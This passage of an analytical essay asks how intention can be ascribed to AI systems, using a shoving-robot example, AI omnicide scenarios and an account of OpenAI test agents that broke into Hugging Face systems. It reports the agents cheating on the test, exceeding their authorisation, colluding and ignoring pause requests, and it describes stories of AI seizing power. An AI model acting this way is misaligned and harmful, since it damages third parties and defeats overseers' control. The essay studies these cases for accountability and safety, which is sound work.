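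This result seems too lenient. Terror Bomber could similarly argue that he only needs the enemy to believe that the children are dead, and that their actual deaths contribute nothing further. We can separate almost any harm from the useful result that comes with it if our description is fine enough.

One response is to treat the removal and the injury as a single outcome, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would for an agent that can't imagine one without the other. This treatment doesn't fit a robot that could have asked the worker to move.

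American civil law relies on knowledge instead. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of that law. If someone acts knowing that a result is certain or substantially certain, the law treats them as if they had desired it. A woman who knows that her shove will break the worker's wrist can't excuse herself by saying that she only wanted him off the sensor. But the rule covers the crate as well as the wrist if she knows that both harms will follow, so liability no longer depends on whether a harm was a means or a side effect. The rule also doesn't settle the case of a network that makes no predictions about wrists.

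We can learn more about the robot by giving it a bell that makes the worker step off the sensor. If ringing takes one step, the delivery takes 9 steps and earns 0.55, which beats the 0.50 from shoving. A robot that only wants an empty sensor will ring the bell. A robot that knows about the bell and shoves anyway may want something more than an empty sensor. Networks A and B would also keep shoving, but only because neither has a rule for bells.

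If ringing takes three steps, the delivery earns only 0.45 and the robot goes back to shoving. It is willing to injure a man to save one step. The injury still isn't its aim, but we now know that avoiding the injury is worth less than 0.05 to the robot. We learn more about how dangerous the robot is from that limit than from calling the injury "incidental".

### Intent to kill and human extinction

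The same difficulties arise on a much larger scale in the study of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies such events first by whether the killing was intended and, if it was, by whether the intent belonged to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The paper illustrates each of the five categories with a story, presented as a possibility to avoid and not as a prediction.

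| Story | Original category | If networks lack intentions | If training is the bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots take over the economy and farming stops | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional, unless training selected for killing protesters |
| Automated border defences escalate into a world war | States | States | States |
| A robotics company releases a deadly pathogen | Institutions | Institutions | Institutions |
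| Terrorists rehearse the killing in simulated worlds | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals |
| AI systems seize power and use people as raw material | AI itself | Unintentional, unless the human war before it counts | Unintentional, unless training selected for the killing |

Three of the stories keep their category even if the drones and other AI systems have no intentions, because people supply the intent. In the story about border defences, political leaders write the rules that determine when drones attack. The company releases its pathogen to protect its staff and gain a bargaining chip, and the terrorists want humanity dead.

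Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it results from an intent to kill only some people, even though the leaders don't set out to kill everyone. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. As they describe it, if one intentional murder also kills many bystanders, the law treats all the deaths as murder.

This rule makes the farming story harder to classify as unintentional harm. In the story, machines find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people eventually starve. Before that, some people protest violently to regain political control, and the machines kill them "as pests". If machines can have intentions, these machines intended to kill the protesters. Critch and Tsimerman can reply that the others starved because farming had stopped, not because the protesters died. But if the protesters had won, they might have restored the farms.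 The story fits the unintentional category more clearly if networks lack intentions, because then there is no intent to transfer.

The classification changes most for the story about AI itself. A social media system realises that people might switch it off, obtains a more capable AI, and takes over with its help. After a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't, the AI systems build an economy that doesn't need humans. They then use the survivors as building material and fuel. If networks can't intend anything, this final step involves no intent to kill, so the story counts as unintentional harm unless we trace the last deaths back to the people who fought the war.

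Even if networks can have intentions, the AI systems strictly speaking intend to use people, not to kill them, because they need the material in human bodies and gain nothing from the deaths themselves. Similarly, the robot intends to move the worker, not to break his wrist. We could still call the killing intentional because the systems must know that people will die. But by that standard the end of farming may be intentional too, since many in the story accept it as an inevitable side effect of progress. Critch and Tsimerman could point to the earlier war as evidence of an intent to kill, though the final extermination has a different purpose.

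"Intended" can mean that somebody sought an outcome, that some process selected for it, or only that somebody knew it would follow. In the farming story, nobody seeks the famine, which is a side effect of the market selecting for profit. If people and machines foresee the famine and carry on, it is intentional only in the third sense. Calling it an accident would also be misleading, because they expected it.

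A different mismatch between intended and actual harm arises if a would-be dictator builds an AI to seize power for himself and it kills everyone, including him. His aim matters a great deal for judging his character, but it may matter less for preventing the deaths, because the AI would have been just as dangerous in the hands of someone with better aims who also couldn't control it.

If we treat training as the bearer of intention, whether it intended the harm depends on what it selected for. The social media system's developers had trained it to imitate people, so training selected for imitation. The system's human-like desire to survive was a by-product, like the colour of the balls in Sober's toy. On this reading, training did not intend the killing, just as it did not intend the robot's crate to fall. The answer might be different if developers had rewarded the system for removing people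 who threatened it. But the classification has no category for a training process, so we would still have to assign the intent to the AI or to the institution that trained it.

Critch and Tsimerman say that each category calls for different preventive measures. This claim is harder to maintain if a theory of intention can put a famine and an extermination that looks deliberate in the same category. Protecting farmland would help against the famine but would do little to stop machines already collecting people for fuel.

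### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

A real case provides better evidence about reasons than networks A and B do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account of the agents' reasons in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

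METR classified the agents' main motives for joining the attack. Around 60% wanted to understand the program that scored the test or get its source code. Roughly 30% wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts, though METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and says attempts to look them up online were a primary driver. On either account, the agents broke in to get information that might help them pass the test. If we count the break-in as the harm, it was instrumental. Neither account lists harming Hugging Face as a motive, so there is no evidence here of terminal harm.

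The agents' false beliefs make this reading more convincing. According to OpenAI, most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag. They told the others, and in many cases agents kept working on the attack days after finding the flag. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work did not raise their scores.

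Selection alone can't explain why the agents broke in even though they had the flag, because doing so brought no reward that could have reinforced it at the time. A desire to pass, combined with a mistaken belief about the scoring, explains it well. The case also comes close to a test in which an agent is guaranteed an outcome to see whether it still acts. Having the flag didn't stop the agents, so getting it can't have been their whole reason. To find out whether passing was their whole reason, investigators could truthfully tell copies of the agents that the flag alone would earn a pass, and see whether they still broke in.

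Some agents might carry on for the sake of the others. METR found that agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and that some risked failing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. The investigators would therefore have to guarantee that the other agents would pass too. METR also reports that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. For those agents, calling the attack "instrumental" means that they were looking for something useful more than following a definite plan.

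The agents fit the planning theory better than networks A and B do. Many concluded that their tasks were impossible, gave up on solving them properly, and looked for another way to pass. We would expect this of an agent that drops a hopeless plan but keeps its larger goal. Their plans also ruled out some options. One agent suggested to the others that they email a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access.

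Much of this evidence comes from written reasoning, in which a model can rationalise a choice it has already made. METR's investigators could read roughly 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, but they could not question the main model involved, so they couldn't change its beliefs and watch what it did. The argument from the false belief is stronger than a single statement of motive because it also explains why the agents kept going.

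Many agents knew they were doing something wrong. METR found that they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, so "we should continue". Another declined to take part. A third carried on but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks.

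An agent can know that an act is unauthorised without predicting the damage it will do. The third agent had a particular harm in mind and avoided it. We could say that the others obliquely intended a specific result, such as a costly clean-up, only if we had evidence that they regarded it as virtually certain. Without that evidence, the break-in is instrumental and any further damage is incidental. This is similar to the difference between moving a worker and injuring him, because the agents needed access to Hugging Face's systems but gained nothing from the company's losses.

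It is less clear that the network alone had the intention. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that these attempts could be more than a hundred times less frequent when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ChatGPT. The aim therefore seems to belong to the network in a particular setting. That setting included other agents. One agent had stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

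It is better to ascribe aims to individual agents and say how they influenced each other than to ascribe one intention to the whole group. Some agents called themselves a swarm or a collective, but OpenAI also describes agents that ignored requests to pause, got in each other's way or refused to join. A single shared aim would predict this behaviour poorly.

Training's contribution is uncertain. During one training run that fed into the main model, OpenAI saw a rise in complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to what happened in July. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. At most, training selected for a general habit of probing, and nobody has shown that it selected for breaking into another company. The entry for the training process would be "none".

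For the people at OpenAI, the attack was a side effect of measuring what their models could do. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Neither fact shows that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face, and whether someone should have foreseen it is a question about negligence.

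### Replacing the label or the concept

The simplest remedy is for every label to come with the bearer of the intention and the account of intention used. An investigator would write that the break-in was instrumental for the agents in their test setting, judging by their reasoning and persistence, and that it had no category for the training process. This would end disputes in which people agree on the facts but have different systems in mind, but it wouldn't stop a firm from choosing the account that suits it best. The robot's makers could cite the planning theory, report that the network has no plan, and leave out that they released it after watching it shove people. An investigator should therefore report the developers' row as well as the network's.

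A more radical remedy is to stop talking about intention and report what the harm depends on. Anyone can check, without deciding what a network wants, whether it still shoves when the door is open or after retraining with a jammed sensor. Engineers can use the results to work out what to change.

The same approach works for some of the findings about Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This suggests giving agents an acceptable way to stop when a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is extending training that rewards them for doing so.

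But beliefs and goals are hard to leave out. The agents carried on partly because they had a false belief about the scoring program, and a list of causes that omitted this belief would miss one of the easiest things to correct. A full list would also be endless, since the shove depends on the robot's battery as much as on the door. We need a reason to mention the door and not the battery, and the robot's apparent goal often provides one.

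Ayres and Balkin propose that the law avoid the question of what a program really intends. They worry that if liability requires an intention and programs have none, people could escape liability by using a program in place of a human. For companies and other bodies that lack a single human mind, courts already either ascribe an intention regardless of what anyone had in mind or apply an objective standard such as reasonable care.

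The proposal uses both methods. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law would require proof that a person acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably. Responsibility always falls on people, who might be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for making it available to others when it poses foreseeable risks.

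Ayres and Balkin give the example of a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. An American public figure who sues for defamation normally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would treat it as a product that may be defectively designed, and ask whether its makers chose the training data carefully, tested the system and added filters. If a person deliberately prompted it to produce defamatory material about a public figure, the law could still consider that person's intention.

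The main argument for holding AI programs to a stricter rule doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. The law often protects people who lacked a guilty state of mind because a stricter rule could frighten them out of saying or doing valuable things. Programs have no such liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence them. The stricter rule does fall on developers, who can be frightened out of building something useful. But companies that make other products already have to take reasonable care, so this is a reason to set the standard sensibly rather than to exempt AI.

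Under an objective standard, the difference between the robot's shove and the crate's fall matters much less. A court would ask whether a careful firm would have tested the robot near people and whether it would have accepted two extra steps to keep the crate upright. Slowing down gives up only 0.10 of the return, so the firm would have trouble defending its choice. If the court instead presumed that the robot intended all the foreseeable consequences, it would treat the shove and the fall alike. That may be acceptable for compensating the workers, but it wouldn't accurately describe what the robot was doing.

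An objective standard still requires someone to decide what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will say they couldn't have foreseen a harm because it came about in a novel, complex or obscure way. It argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. The robot's developers, for example, may not have predicted that a worker on a sensor would lead to a shove and then a falling crate, but they could easily have predicted that a fast robot with no penalty for hurting people might hurt someone.

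Others would keep intention for limited purposes. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when particular legal rules should treat an AI's conduct as intentional, without making the AI a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. Their approach suits the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than it suits networks A and B. Ayres and Balkin wrote in 2024 that the programs of the day lacked intentions in the way humans have them. That is harder to assume of agents that discuss whether an attack is authorised before joining it. But their case for holding people responsible doesn't depend on this claim, because a firm can be careless with an agent whether or not the agent has intentions.

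A court could use either approach to decide who should compensate the worker without learning why the robot shoved him. The engineer who has to prevent another shove needs that explanation, because holding the door open would stop network B from shoving but would make no difference to network A.
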